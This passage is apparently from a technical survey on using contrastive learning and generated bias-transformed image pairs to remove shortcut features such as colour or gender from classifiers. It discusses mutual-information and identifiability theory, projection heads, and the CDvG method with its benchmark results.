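If the partner keeps its colour, an encoder that reads only colour reaches the maximum mutual information of $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ nats, so the objective does not reward learning shape. Redrawing the partner's colour at random reduces that encoder's mutual information to 0, because the two views' colours are then independent. The mutual-information argument is therefore right that the encoder cannot rely on colour alone.

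The objective doesn't rule out keeping colour. An encoder that reads both digit and colour still reaches 2.30 nats with redrawn colours, because the copy's random colour doesn't change the total. This encoder therefore scores the same as one that ignores colour, and a classifier trained on the first encoder's output can go back to using colour.

The problem is worse with separate encoders for originals and copies. The encoder for originals could read only colour, and the encoder for copies only shape. Because colour determines the digit in the originals, the two outputs would still reach 2.30 nats of mutual information, even though the encoder for originals would have learned only the shortcut.

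The calculation in the previous section favoured the digit-only embedding because the loss compared embeddings by cosine similarity, and a colour that differs between the views lowers the similarity of the pair. A flexible critic could learn to ignore the colour part of each embedding, which would remove the advantage. Removing colour therefore depends on a rigid critic and a shared encoder. In mutual-information terms, the rigid critic is a defect because it loosens the bound.

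The last column shows the same point more clearly. Suppose a fixed rule turns red into green, green into blue, and so on through all ten colours and back to red. The old colour determines the new one, so the mutual information between the views includes all of the colour information, and an encoder that reads only colour again reaches 2.30 nats. Requiring one encoder to map both views to the same point removes the colour. A red 3 and its green copy can have the same embedding only if red and green have the same code. Green and blue must then have the same code too, and so on until all ten colours are indistinguishable.

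An encoder can meet even this demand and still keep some information about the bias. If the rule swaps colours in pairs, red with green and blue with yellow, the encoder can record which pair a colour belongs to. That code takes five values and carries $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ nats, enough to narrow the digit to two possibilities out of ten. Choosing the target colour at random, as Jung and colleagues do, prevents this. The problem does not arise for a bias with only two values, such as gender in BFFHQ, even when the transformation always switches it, because there is only one pair.

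### Sufficient and minimal

Two terms from information theory separate what the bound promises from what it omits. Let $W$ be everything the two views share and $U$ everything that only one view, $X$, contains. A representation $Z$ of $X$ is sufficient if it keeps all the shared information, and minimal if it keeps none of the rest:

$$I(Z;W) = I(X;W) \qquad \text{and} \qquad I(Z;U) = 0$$

For a copy with a random colour, $W$ is the digit and $U$ is the colour. An encoder that encodes only the digit is sufficient and minimal, while one that encodes both digit and colour is sufficient but not minimal. An encoder that gives every image the same output is minimal but not sufficient.

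Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Multimodal Representations through an Information Bottleneck*, use these definitions to argue that InfoNCE pushes towards sufficiency and sets no condition on $U$. To measure how much private information survives, they used synthetic images of simple objects, each with a list of the factors that produced it, such as shape, size, position and colour. They trained an image encoder and a list encoder with InfoNCE, leaving one factor off every list. An image encoder that kept only shared content would have lost that factor. They then trained a linear classifier to recover the missing factor from the image representation and recorded the share of the uncertainty about it that the classifier removed.

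On the Shapes3D dataset, the classifier removed 54% of the uncertainty about object colour when colour was missing from the lists. On MPI3D, images of a robot arm holding objects, it removed 69%. It removed 77% of the uncertainty about shape on DSprites, a set of simple two-dimensional shapes, but only 9% on Shapes3D. For position, the figure ranged from 9% to 16% across the three datasets. These are lower limits, because a linear classifier misses information stored in a more complicated form.

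The type of network mattered for some factors but not for colour. When the researchers replaced the convolutional image encoder with a small vision transformer, the figure for position fell to 3% or less, but colour stayed at 54% on Shapes3D and 64% on MPI3D. Deeper encoders tended to remove more private information.

Higher temperatures also removed more private features, even though the earlier result showed that a low temperature increases the penalty for encoding colour. A low temperature also increases the reward for spreading embeddings apart, which private features help with, and in these experiments that reward seems to have outweighed the penalty. The set-up also differs from debiasing in having two separate encoders, so nothing forces the two views to share a code.

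Almudévar and colleagues' remedy is to add a penalty on the distance between the representations of a pair:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{InfoNCE}} + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z - z' \rVert^2$$

They derive it as an upper limit on the information a representation keeps about its input, for representations with a fixed amount of Gaussian noise. For unit-length embeddings it equals $4\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the misalignment from the previous section, so it puts extra weight on alignment. A larger $\beta$ removed more private information but also some shared information.

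When the temperature was trainable, training lowered it as $\beta$ rose, which partly undid the penalty by letting the encoder keep more private information. At the highest values of $\beta$, the encoder kept about as much private information as with no penalty. Anyone who adds such a penalty to remove a bias should probably hold the temperature constant.

They also tried the penalty on real photographs, training a small network that connects an image encoder to a language model. They scored captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions, and retrieval by how often the right match ranked first.

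| Weight $\beta$ | Captioning (CIDEr) | Finding the text for an image | Finding the image for a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.7 | 64.2% | 52.3% |
| 0.03 | 92.6 | 63.9% | 52.1% |
| 0.1 | 93.0 | 63.0% | 50.4% |
| 0.3 | 90.5 | 59.6% | 47.1% |

Captions improved slightly up to a weight of 0.1 but got worse at 0.3, while retrieval got worse with every increase. Almudévar and colleagues think captioning benefits from minimal representations because the language model can't use visual details that never appear in captions, whereas retrieval needs as much shared detail as possible. The best weight therefore depends on the task, and the same tradeoff applies to a debiasing method with a strong alignment term.

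### What survives below the projection head

In most systems, this argument applies to the output of the projection head, not to the encoder that is kept after training. By the data processing inequality, the head cannot add information about colour, so the encoder's output always contains at least as much as the head's, though how much more is an open question.

Chen and colleagues conjectured that the head absorbs the invariance and lets the encoder keep details such as colour and orientation. They checked this with the probe tests described in the previous section, and the results agreed. Later measurements also support it. *Self-supervised learning of Split Invariant Equivariant representations* (2023) reports how well a network could predict an object's rotation, scored by $R^2$. The score fell from 0.50 before the head to 0.23 after it for SimCLR, and from 0.41 to 0.23 for VICReg, which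 uses no negatives.

Two papers give theoretical accounts of why this happens. *The Geometry of Projection Heads* (2026) proves that a head which enforces invariance flattens the directions in which the transformation moves an image, and that the head's output then carries less information about the transformation than the encoder's. In the paper's example, a model is pretrained to ignore colour changes and then used to tell cat breeds apart by coat colour, and only the layer before the head can still do this. *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck* (2025) treats the head as a filter and ties the encoder's usefulness for later tasks to how much irrelevant information the head screens out.

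Both accounts present the encoder's extra information as a benefit, which it is for general pretraining, but it is a hazard for debiasing because coat colour in the cat example plays the same role as digit colour in Colored MNIST. The head's output can also retain unwanted information. In a test described in *Substance or Style* (2023), a classifier used SimCLR's representations to identify the transformation applied to an image. With a small network as the classifier, the layer before the head did 14.88% better than the head's output on a fine-grained version of the task. But a much wider network improved the results from the head's output by 10.66%, so that output still contained some detail that a linear classifier couldn't read. A check for leftover colour should therefore examine the layer that the final classifier will use, with both linear and nonlinear probes.

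## Conditions under which the shared signal is recovered

The mutual-information bound does not establish that an encoder has dropped the colour of a digit. Identifiability research comes closer by studying when the data and training objective together determine what an encoder must represent. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves the central theorem for paired views. If the pairs meet certain conditions, the best possible encoder keeps everything the two views share and nothing else.

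### The theorem

The theorem treats an image as the output of a function $f$ with two inputs. The content $c$ has the same value in both views, while the style $s$ may change:

$$x = f(c, s), \qquad \tilde{x} = f(c, \tilde{s})$$

For a digit, $f$ renders the shape $c$ in the colour $s$, and the second view shows the same shape in a new colour. Content also includes anything else the transformation does not change, such as the slant of the handwriting.

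Many earlier theorems of this kind required the hidden variables to be independent of one another. This theorem allows style to depend on content, as in a biased dataset where the digit influences the color and most 3s are red.

The encoder $g$ outputs as many numbers as there are content variables, each between 0 and 1, and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde{x}) \rVert^2 - H(g(x))$$

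The first term is alignment, and the entropy $H$ measures how widely the outputs spread. With very many negatives, InfoNCE behaves like this objective, which connects the objective to the limit Wang and Isola derived.

Under the theorem's conditions, every encoder that minimises the objective satisfies $g(x) = h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$. Researchers call this identifying the content "up to an invertible map". Two images get the same output if and only if they have the same content, whatever their colours. However, $h$ can be nonlinear and can mix the content variables, so one coordinate of the output might combine slant with stroke thickness. The theorem therefore doesn't ensure that a linear classifier can predict the digit from the output.

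### What the conditions require of a recoloured copy

1. Content is exactly the same in both views, so recolouring must not smudge or crop the digit.
2. One process produces both views. The green copy has to look like a green digit from the same source, without traces of editing.
3. That process is smooth and invertible, so each picture determines its digit and its colour. A digit in the colour of its background breaks this condition.
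4. Every style variable has some chance of changing, and its new value can fall anywhere in a small range around the old one. A fixed rule that swaps colours in pairs, like the one in the previous section, fails here.
5. Every combination of content and style can occur in the original data. Colored MNIST without bias-conflicting images fails this test, but random recolouring can make up for it, because it can pair each red 3 with a 3 of any colour.
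6. The encoder's output has as many dimensions as there are content variables.
7. Training has unlimited data and reaches the lowest possible loss.

The theorem also assumes all the hidden variables are continuous, but digit identity and the gender label in BFFHQ are discrete. Von Kügelgen and colleagues still expect their results to hold more broadly.

### Why the best encoder ignores colour

The first of the proof's three steps shows that an encoder can minimise the alignment term and maximise entropy at once. This encoder rescales the true content so that its outputs are uniformly distributed on the unit cube. The two views then have identical outputs, so the alignment term is zero, and no distribution on the cube has higher entropy than the uniform one. Any other minimiser must therefore match this encoder on both terms.

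The second step assumes that some minimiser depends on colour and derives a contradiction. Because the encoder is smooth, its output must rise or fall steadily over some small range of colours. Conditions 4 and 5 ensure that in some share of the pairs, the original's colour lies just above a point in that range and the copy's lies just below it. The encoder's outputs for those two views differ, so the alignment term is above zero and the encoder is not a minimiser.

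The output can therefore depend only on content. The last step is to show that a smooth function that spreads content evenly over the cube must be invertible, so the encoder loses no content.

The theorem holds for any rate of recolouring above zero. In the earlier example with ten digits and ten colours, at least 35% of pairs had to be recoloured at temperature 0.5 to remove the incentive to encode colour. In the theorem, content alone fills the available space, so encoding colour can't improve the spread as it did in the example.

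Condition 6 matters for the same reason. When von Kügelgen and colleagues gave the encoder more dimensions than there were content variables, it used the spare ones for style, which raises entropy. With too few dimensions, it learned a mixture of the content variables. In *Aligned, yet distinct*, Vo, Martínez-García and colleagues (2026) trained several methods to separate what images and captions share from what belongs to only one of them. They also found that larger representations generally leaked more unwanted information.

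### Simulations and rendered objects

Von Kügelgen and colleagues first tested the theorem on simulated data with five content and five style variables, which a random neural network mixed into observations. They trained an encoder with InfoNCE and measured how well a nonlinear regression could recover each group from the encoder's output. The $R^2$ for content was at least 0.98 in every setting. For style it was 0.07 when all the variables were independent and 0.80 when style depended on content.

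Content alone predicts much of the style in the setting where the score was 0.80, so that score does not show that the encoder kept style. Similarly, in a heavily biased Colored MNIST, the output of a perfect digit-only encoder would be enough to predict the colour of 99% of the images. A test for leftover colour should therefore use images in which colour and digit are unrelated. In another setting, the style variables depended on one another but not on content, and the score was 0.37. Content can't explain that score, so the encoder probably did keep some style.

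The second test used Causal3DIdent, a dataset of rendered scenes that the researchers made with seven object classes, including teapots, hares and dragons. Ten other variables set the positions, rotations and hues of the object and its lighting. Some variables depend on others, so hares, for example, tend to blend into their surroundings. The researchers made pairs either by changing chosen variables and rendering the scene again or by editing the finished image, as SimCLR does. The table gives classification accuracy for the object's class and $R^2$ for the other variables.

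| How the views differ | Class | Object position | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered again with new hues | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Rendered again with new positions | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Edited: colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Edited: small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Edited: small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

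Re-rendering the scene always preserved the class. When it was re-rendered with new hues, background hue disappeared from the representation, but object hue still scored 0.30, probably because the class helps to predict it. Colour distortion also removed the hues, but class accuracy fell to 42%. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that hue is a single number in these scenes, whereas colour distortion produces rich combinations of colours that the renderer never would. An encoder may then learn regularities of the editing instead of the class. Image edits also tend to change several variables together. For example, rotating the picture moves the object as well as turning it. A bias transformation is safer if it imitates the process that produced the data.

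With small crops alone, the encoder learned the background hue perfectly but predicted the class no better than chance. Two crops of a scene may show different parts of the object, or none of it, but they nearly always share the background hue, so the hue is the shared content for those pairs.

The shared signal is whatever the pairs hold fixed, whether or not it is relevant to the task. If a transformation replaces the lake behind a waterbird but keeps the grey light of a lakeside photograph, the light counts as content, and the theorem guarantees that the encoder keeps it. Karakasis and Saad (2026) warn in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* that a high correlation between two transformed views may come from the transformations themselves rather than from anything real that the views have in common.

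### A bias that changes only partly

An image generator may leave some water in the new forest background and may also blur the bird. Van Assel, Regev and colleagues (2026) analysed such imperfect pairs with a linear model in *When to Align, When to Predict*. Each view contains signal directions and nuisance directions. A signal direction has a part with variance $\kappa^2$ that both views share, plus separate noise with variance $\gamma_x$ in one view and $\gamma_y$ in the other. A nuisance direction has correlation $\nu$ across the views, which is 0 if the transformation randomised it completely and 1 if it stayed the same.

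The method they call alignment rescales each view so that all its directions have equal variance, then keeps the directions that correlate most strongly across the views. In the linear case this is canonical correlation analysis, which Hotelling introduced in 1936. The correlation of a signal direction is

$$\rho = \frac{\kappa^2}{\sqrt{(\kappa^2+\gamma_x)(\kappa^2+\gamma_y)}}$$

and it competes directly with $\nu$. Take $\kappa = 2$ and noise variance 1 in each view. The signal scores $4/\sqrt{5 \cdot 5} = 0.8$, so it beats a nuisance with $\nu = 0.5$ but loses to one with $\nu = 0.9$. If the encoder has room for only one direction, it then keeps the nuisance.

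The outcome also depends on how much the transformation damages the signal. If it raises the noise in the second view from 1 to 16, the signal's score falls to $4/\sqrt{5 \cdot 20} = 0.4$. The nuisance with $\nu = 0.5$ then scores higher than the signal, even though the transformation changes the nuisance as much as before.

For a recoloured digit, $\nu$ is the correlation between the colours of the two views. If the transformation redraws the colour at random in a share $r$ of the pairs, this correlation is $1 - r$. Training can then recover a signal with a score of 0.8 only if the transformation redraws more than a fifth of the colours.

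When the signal has no noise, $\rho$ is 1, which is higher than the corresponding value for any nuisance that changes at all. This agrees with the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues, which requires content to be identical across views and style to change with some nonzero probability. If the transformation disturbs the signal, recovery also depends on how often the bias changes.

A network can also learn from pairs by predicting one view from the other. In the linear model, the signal then scores $\kappa^2/\sqrt{\kappa^2+\gamma_x}$, and the nuisance scores $\nu$ times its standard deviation in the predicted view. With the same numbers, the signal scores 1.79. A nuisance with $\nu = 0.5$ and variance 50 scores 3.54, so it outscores the signal, although it does not under alignment. Prediction is therefore a poor choice when the bias takes up much of the image, as a background does.

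Van Assel and colleagues compared the methods on 5,000 simulated pairs with 20 dimensions per view, three of them signal. They raised $\nu$ in steps from 0 to 0.95 and measured the distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the directions each method kept and the true signal directions. With a distance above 0.5 counted as failure, prediction failed at $\nu \approx 0.14$, InfoNCE at 0.88 and canonical correlation analysis at 0.95. The formula for $\rho$ gives the three signal directions scores of 0.89, 0.94 and 0.97, so the theory predicts that the alignment methods fail in this range.

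InfoNCE's negatives did not protect it from a correlated nuisance. Negatives help an encoder discard features that many images in the batch share. But a correlated nuisance, like the signal, matches between an image and its partner and differs between unrelated images, so the negatives can't separate the two. Temperature also made almost no difference, since changing it from 0.1 to 0.05 or 0.5 moved the distance by at most 0.014.

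The model assumes that signal and nuisance are uncorrelated within each view. In biased data such as Colored MNIST they are correlated, and the separate encoders this analysis uses for the two views could exploit that correlation in the way the previous section described. The condition $\rho > \nu$ is therefore too weak for bias removal unless one encoder processes both views. The formula also assumes linear encoders and unlimited data, although the general pattern reappeared when the researchers trained deep networks on pairs of rendered images from two virtual cameras.

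Van Assel and colleagues also propose a check to run before training. It computes the correlated directions in a small labelled sample, uses the labels to decide which are signal, and compares the weakest signal direction with the strongest nuisance direction. In their tests, a few hundred labelled pairs usually gave the same result as the full sample. The labels were essential, because with automatic clusters in their place the check wrongly detected shared signal in a pair of astronomical datasets.

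The check also showed that removing one nuisance can leave another in its place. In measurements of RNA and proteins from the same cells, the strongest nuisance came largely from the laboratory batch, and correcting for batch left another batch-related direction.

### Features that change by different amounts

Image transformations rarely divide features neatly into fixed and random ones. A crop can change an object's position a lot, while a blur changes its sharpness a little. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE*, give each hidden variable its own concentration $\Lambda_i$, which measures how close the partner's value stays to the original's:

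$$p(z^+ \mid z) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_i \Lambda_i (z^+_i - z_i)^2\Big)$$

In a simulation with ten variables, five changed more between views than the others. Ordinary InfoNCE recovered the steadier five and almost completely lost the rest ($R^2$ near 0), even though the two views still partly agreed on them. This is encouraging for debiasing, because a bias may disappear without full randomisation if it changes clearly more than the signal. However, the same mechanism can remove a part of the signal that the transformation disturbs.

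Rusak and colleagues regard this loss of information as a defect and correct it with AnInfoNCE, a version of InfoNCE that learns a separate weight for each dimension. They prove that it recovers all the variables, up to rotations among those that change equally. On artificial digit images with ten variables that changed by different amounts, AnInfoNCE recovered 99.7% of the variation, compared with 77.4% for InfoNCE.

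On real photographs, recovering more information had a drawback. The researchers measured how accurately a linear classifier could detect changes in brightness, contrast, hue and similar properties from the encoder's output, where random guessing is 50% accurate.

| Dataset and loss | Detecting image changes | Classifying the object |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, InfoNCE | 57.7% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10, AnInfoNCE | 80.5% | 88.4% |
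| ImageNet, InfoNCE | 74.4% | 68.2% |
| ImageNet, AnInfoNCE | 79.3% | 59.0% |

A loss that recovers every hidden variable would also recover the bias, which the classifier could then use as a shortcut, so AnInfoNCE is unsuited to removing a bias. Rusak and colleagues attribute its drop in accuracy mainly to the image edits. On Causal3DIdent, both InfoNCE and AnInfoNCE reached perfect class accuracy when the researchers made pairs by changing the hidden variables directly, but accuracy under AnInfoNCE dropped to 84% with ordinary edits. On MNIST, the changes that edits caused in the hidden variables did not follow the bell curve that the theory assumes, and some had two peaks.

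### Does the classifier get a usable representation?

Identifying the content guarantees only that the representation contains the information. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) studies when contrastive training also preserves distances between the hidden variables. Its "diversity condition" requires that the partner of any image can fall anywhere in the range of the data. Bias-transformed pairs deliberately violate this condition, since the partner of a 3 must never be a 7. The paper proves that when the condition fails, an encoder that distorts distances can have a lower loss than any encoder that preserves them. The architecture of the encoder then matters more. A corrected version of the loss puts distance-preserving encoders among the best solutions, but other encoders can do equally well.

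*An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (2025) relates the classification loss to the contrastive loss without requiring the two views in a positive pair to have identical content. It assumes only that their labels differ with probability at most $\alpha$. The gap between the two losses contains a term $4\sqrt{\alpha}$, a term $e/\sqrt{M}$ for $M$ negatives, and terms that grow with the variance of the representations within a class. If 1% of recoloured copies show a different digit, the first term is already 0.4, and with 256 negatives the second is 0.17.

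The variance terms point to a weakness of pairing each image only with its own copy. This pairing pulls a red 3 towards the green version of the same 3 but does not directly pull together 3s written by different people. An encoder can therefore ignore colour and still place those 3s far apart.

### Separate factors, more views and unpaired data

The theorem separates content from style only as whole blocks, so a second bias that both views share stays mixed with the signal. *Variance Fingerprints* (Smith, 2026) shows why, using horizontal and vertical position as an example. An encoder that stores their sum and difference keeps the same information as one that stores the two positions, and the pairs provide no way to distinguish the two encoders if both positions always vary equally.

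In Smith's remedy, each image has a recorded transformation strength, and each factor responds to that strength at a different rate. At strength $s$, for example, the variances might be $e^s$ and $e^{2s}$. Mixing the two factors would then create correlations that are ruled out under the model. The proof assumes that each factor follows a bell curve around a stable mean. In simulations the method recovered individual factors almost perfectly, but its image experiments used transformations that targeted known factors. The method could help separate a known second bias from the signal, but it can't discover an unknown one.

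Vo and colleagues extend the block theorem to any number of views by comparing each view with the average of all of them. For an image and ten recoloured copies, this takes 11 comparisons instead of the 55 needed to compare every pair.

*Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) proves that matching the distributions of unpaired collections of images, called domains, can identify the content even when style depends on it. This would be useful when there are no before-and-after pairs for learning a bias transformation. But the theorem assumes that content has the same distribution in every domain. Sorting a biased Colored MNIST by colour would violate this assumption, because the red domain would consist mostly of 3s and the green one mostly of 7s. A model that matched the two domains would learn to turn red 3s into green 7s.

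## Making the bias-transformed view and training on it

The theory takes the bias transformation as given. To build one, Jung and colleagues train an image translator to turn each digit into any other digit. On biased data, the translator mostly changes the colour, so a red 3 becomes a green 3 instead of a green 7. The green 3 is useful for debiasing because it keeps the digit, whereas a correct translation would not. Their method, Contrastive Debiasing via Generative Bias-transformation (CDvG), pairs these failed translations with the originals. It needs no bias labels or bias-conflicting examples, but the bias must be easier to learn than the signal.

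### Why the translator changes the colour

The translator is a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks that train against each other. *StarGAN* (Choi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for changing attributes of a photograph, such as hair colour or age. A generator $G$ takes an image and a target domain and returns an altered image. A discriminator learns to tell real images from generated ones. A domain classifier $D_{cls}$ on top of the discriminator learns from the real images to predict their domain. In CDvG the domains are the classes of the task.

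For an image $x$ of class $y$ and a random target class $y'$, the generator minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{adv} + \lambda_{cls}\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log D_{cls}(y' \mid G(x,y'))\right] + \lambda_{rec}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - G(G(x,y'),y)\rVert_1$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_{adv}$ is low when the discriminator classifies the output as a real image. The classification term is low when $D_{cls}$ assigns the output to the target class. The reconstruction term measures the pixel-by-pixel difference between the starting image and the output after it is translated back to its original class. Choi and colleagues added it because the other two terms don't guarantee that the output keeps the content of the starting image. They set $\lambda_{cls}$ to 1 and $\lambda_{rec}$ to 10.

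On Colored MNIST, $D_{cls}$ is trained on the same images and labels as an ordinary classifier, so it too learns colour. The generator can then lower the classification term by painting a 3 green. The reconstruction term probably explains why the generator changes little else. To reconstruct the original image, the generator receives the label "3" and can restore the red from that label alone, because nearly every 3 is red. The label doesn't specify the slant and stroke width of a particular 3, so the green version has to retain them. Jung and colleagues raised $\lambda_{rec}$ to 500 for Colored MNIST, which further increases the penalty for losing the handwriting.

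They had reason to expect this from CycleGAN, an earlier image translator. It sometimes failed to turn apples into oranges and instead returned apples with the colour and texture of oranges, even though its training data had no planted bias.

Two measurements support this account. The first is the domain classifier's accuracy during training on Colored MNIST, Corrupted CIFAR-10 and BFFHQ. It rose to nearly 100% on bias-aligned images but stayed low on bias-conflicting images, and how low depended on the strength of the bias.

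To evaluate the generator, Jung and colleagues trained two more classifiers on unbiased data, one to predict the bias (colour or gender) and one to predict the true class. They applied both to the translated images and computed each classifier's loss against the target class. On Colored MNIST, the bias classifier's loss soon fell to zero while the true-class classifier's loss rose, so the images took on the target's colour but not its digit. On BFFHQ, the gap between the losses was much smaller. Gender is a weaker shortcut for age than colour is for digits, and the translator also changed some of the age cues.

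A high loss from the signal classifier shows that a 3 did not become a 7, but a smudge that resembled no digit would also get a high loss. A better test would compare the translated image with its original class. The published examples do show legible digits, and the accuracies below would be hard to reach if the digits were illegible.

StarGAN also limits the views because, according to the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), it mostly changes local areas of an image and learns one fixed mapping for each target domain. Local changes are enough to recolour a digit. On BFFHQ they amount to pink lips and eye make-up in one direction, and thick eyebrows and a beard in the other. Because the mapping is fixed, an image has only as many possible partners as there are classes, ten for a digit and two for a face.

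### The training procedure

Once the generator is ready, CDvG freezes it and trains an encoder $E$, a classifier $C$ and a projection head $H$ together. For each batch:

1. Draw a target class $y'$ for every image, uniformly from all the classes, including the image's own.
2. Translate the image to get $x' = G(x, y')$.
3. Apply a random crop and a random horizontal flip to $x$ and, separately, to $x'$.
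4. Compute the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, for both views against the original label $y$.
5. Compute NT-Xent with the two views as the positive pair, and add it to the cross-entropy with no weighting.
6. Update $E$, $C$ and $H$ to lower the sum.

Jung and colleagues leave out the colour changes that SimCLR relies on, because most of the biases they study involve colour and the translator is supposed to handle those. They also don't flip images in Colored MNIST. The translator is not used at test time.

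They use a temperature of 0.01, a tenth of the best value in SimCLR's ImageNet tests, and don't report results at other temperatures. Batches contain 256 images for the digits and CIFAR photographs and 64 for the faces, so each face has only 126 negatives. With such a low temperature and so few negatives, learning may stall, as described earlier, before the embedding loses the bias.

The classification loss already weakens the link between colour and digit, since it trains the network to label a green 3 as a 3. But half of the training views are still original images. If there are no bias-conflicting examples, all the originals have the usual colour for their digit, and so do a tenth of the translated copies, so colour and label agree in 55% of the views. With two classes instead of ten, they agree in 75%. The classifier can therefore still use colour to predict the label, and a loss that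 compares the two views directly can help reduce this.

### Results without bias-conflicting examples

Jung and colleagues made the hardest version of each dataset by removing every bias-conflicting example from the training set. The table shows percent accuracy averaged over three runs. "Reweighting" is the method from *Learning from Failure*, which deliberately trains a biased network and gives more weight to the examples that network gets wrong.

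| Training method | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | BFFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 12.5 | 16.1 | 37.9 |
| Reweighting | 13.2 | 15.9 | 39.7 |
| CDvG, main results | 96.2 | 28.4 | 48.8 |
| CDvG, last training epoch | 96.0 | 31.2 | 42.8 |

Reweighting doesn't help here because no training examples go against the bias. On Colored MNIST, CDvG comes within a quarter of a point of the 96.41% accuracy that Nam and colleagues got by training a similar network on unbiased data. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, it beats ordinary training by 12 points but still classifies fewer than a third of the images correctly.

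The BFFHQ test contains only the bias-conflicting faces, young men and old women. *Learning Decomposable and Debiased Representations via Attribute-Centric Information Bottlenecks* (2024) explains that half of a balanced test set would be young women and old men, whom a biased classifier gets right anyway. On the bias-conflicting faces, a classifier that used only gender would score 0%, and guessing would score 50%. The 48.8% is therefore slightly below chance, and the classifier's predictions still match gender about as often as age. If it got every bias-aligned face right, its accuracy on a balanced set would be 74.4%, compared with 69.0% for ordinary training.

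The last row comes from a second table in the same paper, which reports accuracy at the final epoch. In that table, the gain on BFFHQ is 4.9 points instead of 10.9. Picking the best epoch for the main results would not explain the difference, because the final-epoch figure for Corrupted CIFAR-10 is higher than the main one. The results on BFFHQ faces are therefore only weak evidence that CDvG removes a natural bias when the training data has no exceptions to it.

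Even when a translation on BFFHQ switches the gender, face shape and hair length may well stay the same. CDvG's image translations work best when the bias is a simple property of the pixels.

Methods that look for bias-conflicting examples do better relative to CDvG when more of those examples are available. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, CDvG scored 31.5% against 25.6% for reweighting when 0.5% of the training images were bias-conflicting, but 42.8% against 48.5% when 5% were. The two approaches combine well because reweighting can apply to the classification loss for both views. The combination scored 39.1% and 52.3% in the same two settings. On BFFHQ with 0.5% bias-conflicting images, it scored 62.2%, against 56.8% for CDvG and 58.1% for reweighting.

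Another way to use the exceptions is to generate more images like them. *Debiasing Classifiers by Amplifying Bias with Latent Diffusion and Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method that trains a biased classifier, takes the 100 training images with the highest loss, and uses them to guide an image generator. If most cats in the training set have dark fur, those 100 images should be mostly cats with light fur. If the set had no light-furred cats, the same step would select 100 images that have high loss for some other reason.

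On Waterbirds, Jung and colleagues report results only for CDvG combined with reweighting. With a ResNet-50, this raised worst-group accuracy from the 60.3% they quote for ordinary training to 84.8%, but lowered overall test accuracy from 97.3% to 91.3%. On Biased MNIST, which has five biases at once, including digit and background colour, CDvG reached 49.5%, compared with 48.6% for the best rival.

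Jung and colleagues also got higher accuracy with StarGAN v2, a newer translator that produces more varied images. They replaced its discriminator with a plain domain classifier so that the model would pick up the bias. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 5% bias-conflicting examples, accuracy rose from 42.8% to 47.8%, though the network is six times larger. They report a gain of only 0.8 points in a second setting, which the table labels as 0% bias-conflicting examples although its other figures match those for 0.5%.

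### How much the contrastive loss adds

CDvG adds translated images and a contrastive loss to ordinary training. Jung and colleagues tested each addition alone on Corrupted CIFAR-10. The variant without a translator applies the contrastive loss to two random crops of the same image.

| Bias-conflicting share in training | Ordinary training | Contrastive loss, no translator | Translated images, no contrastive loss | Both |
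|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 24.3% | 28.4% |
| 0.5% | 20.9% | 20.8% | 26.2% | 31.5% |
| 1% | 24.1% | 21.4% | 28.1% | 33.3% |
| 2% | 29.5% | 24.5% | 31.7% | 35.2% |
| 5% | 41.1% | 31.1% | 42.6% | 42.8% |

When the training set has no exceptions to the bias, the translated images account for 8.2 of the 12.4 points gained and the contrastive loss for the other 4.2. The loss adds about 5 points when exceptions make up 0.5% or 1% of the training set, and 3.5 points at 2%. At 5% it adds 0.2 points, which is less than the variation between runs.

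Jung and colleagues think the contrastive loss helps because the translator makes mistakes. If some of the original fog or frost survives the translation, training on the image with its label does not teach the network to ignore what is left, but pulling the two views together penalises the network's sensitivity to every part of the corruption that changed. The contrastive loss may also help because the original images keep the bias predictive in the classification loss. Their experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations.

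The paper's clearest warning is in the column without a translator, where contrastive training on ordinary crops lowered accuracy at every share from 1% upwards, and by 10 points at 5%. Two crops of a foggy photograph are both foggy, so the loss rewards the network for encoding the fog. This variant also feeds crops to the classifier, which could account for some of the drop in accuracy, and no run uses crops without the contrastive loss.

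A study of medical images isolates the effect of pairing more cleanly. Roschewitz, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Robust image representations with counterfactual contrastive learning*, wanted encoders that ignore which machine took a mammogram. Their main dataset has over 223,000 training images, 90% of them from one model of scanner. For each image they generated the versions that the other scanners would have produced, and then trained three encoders without any diagnostic labels:

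- SimCLR on the real images, with the usual random changes;
- SimCLR on the real and the generated images, with each treated as a separate example;
- SimCLR with each real image and one of its generated versions as the positive pair.

The last two setups used exactly the same images, so only the pairing differed. Roschewitz and colleagues then trained a linear classifier to identify the scanner from each encoder's output. Its accuracy was 85% for the real images alone, 87% with the generated images added, and 68% with pairing. So adding recoloured or re-rendered images to a contrastive training set does not by itself remove the difference from the encoder's output. Even with pairing, the accuracy is far above chance, and it is only a lower limit on how well the scanner can be identified, because the classifier was linear.

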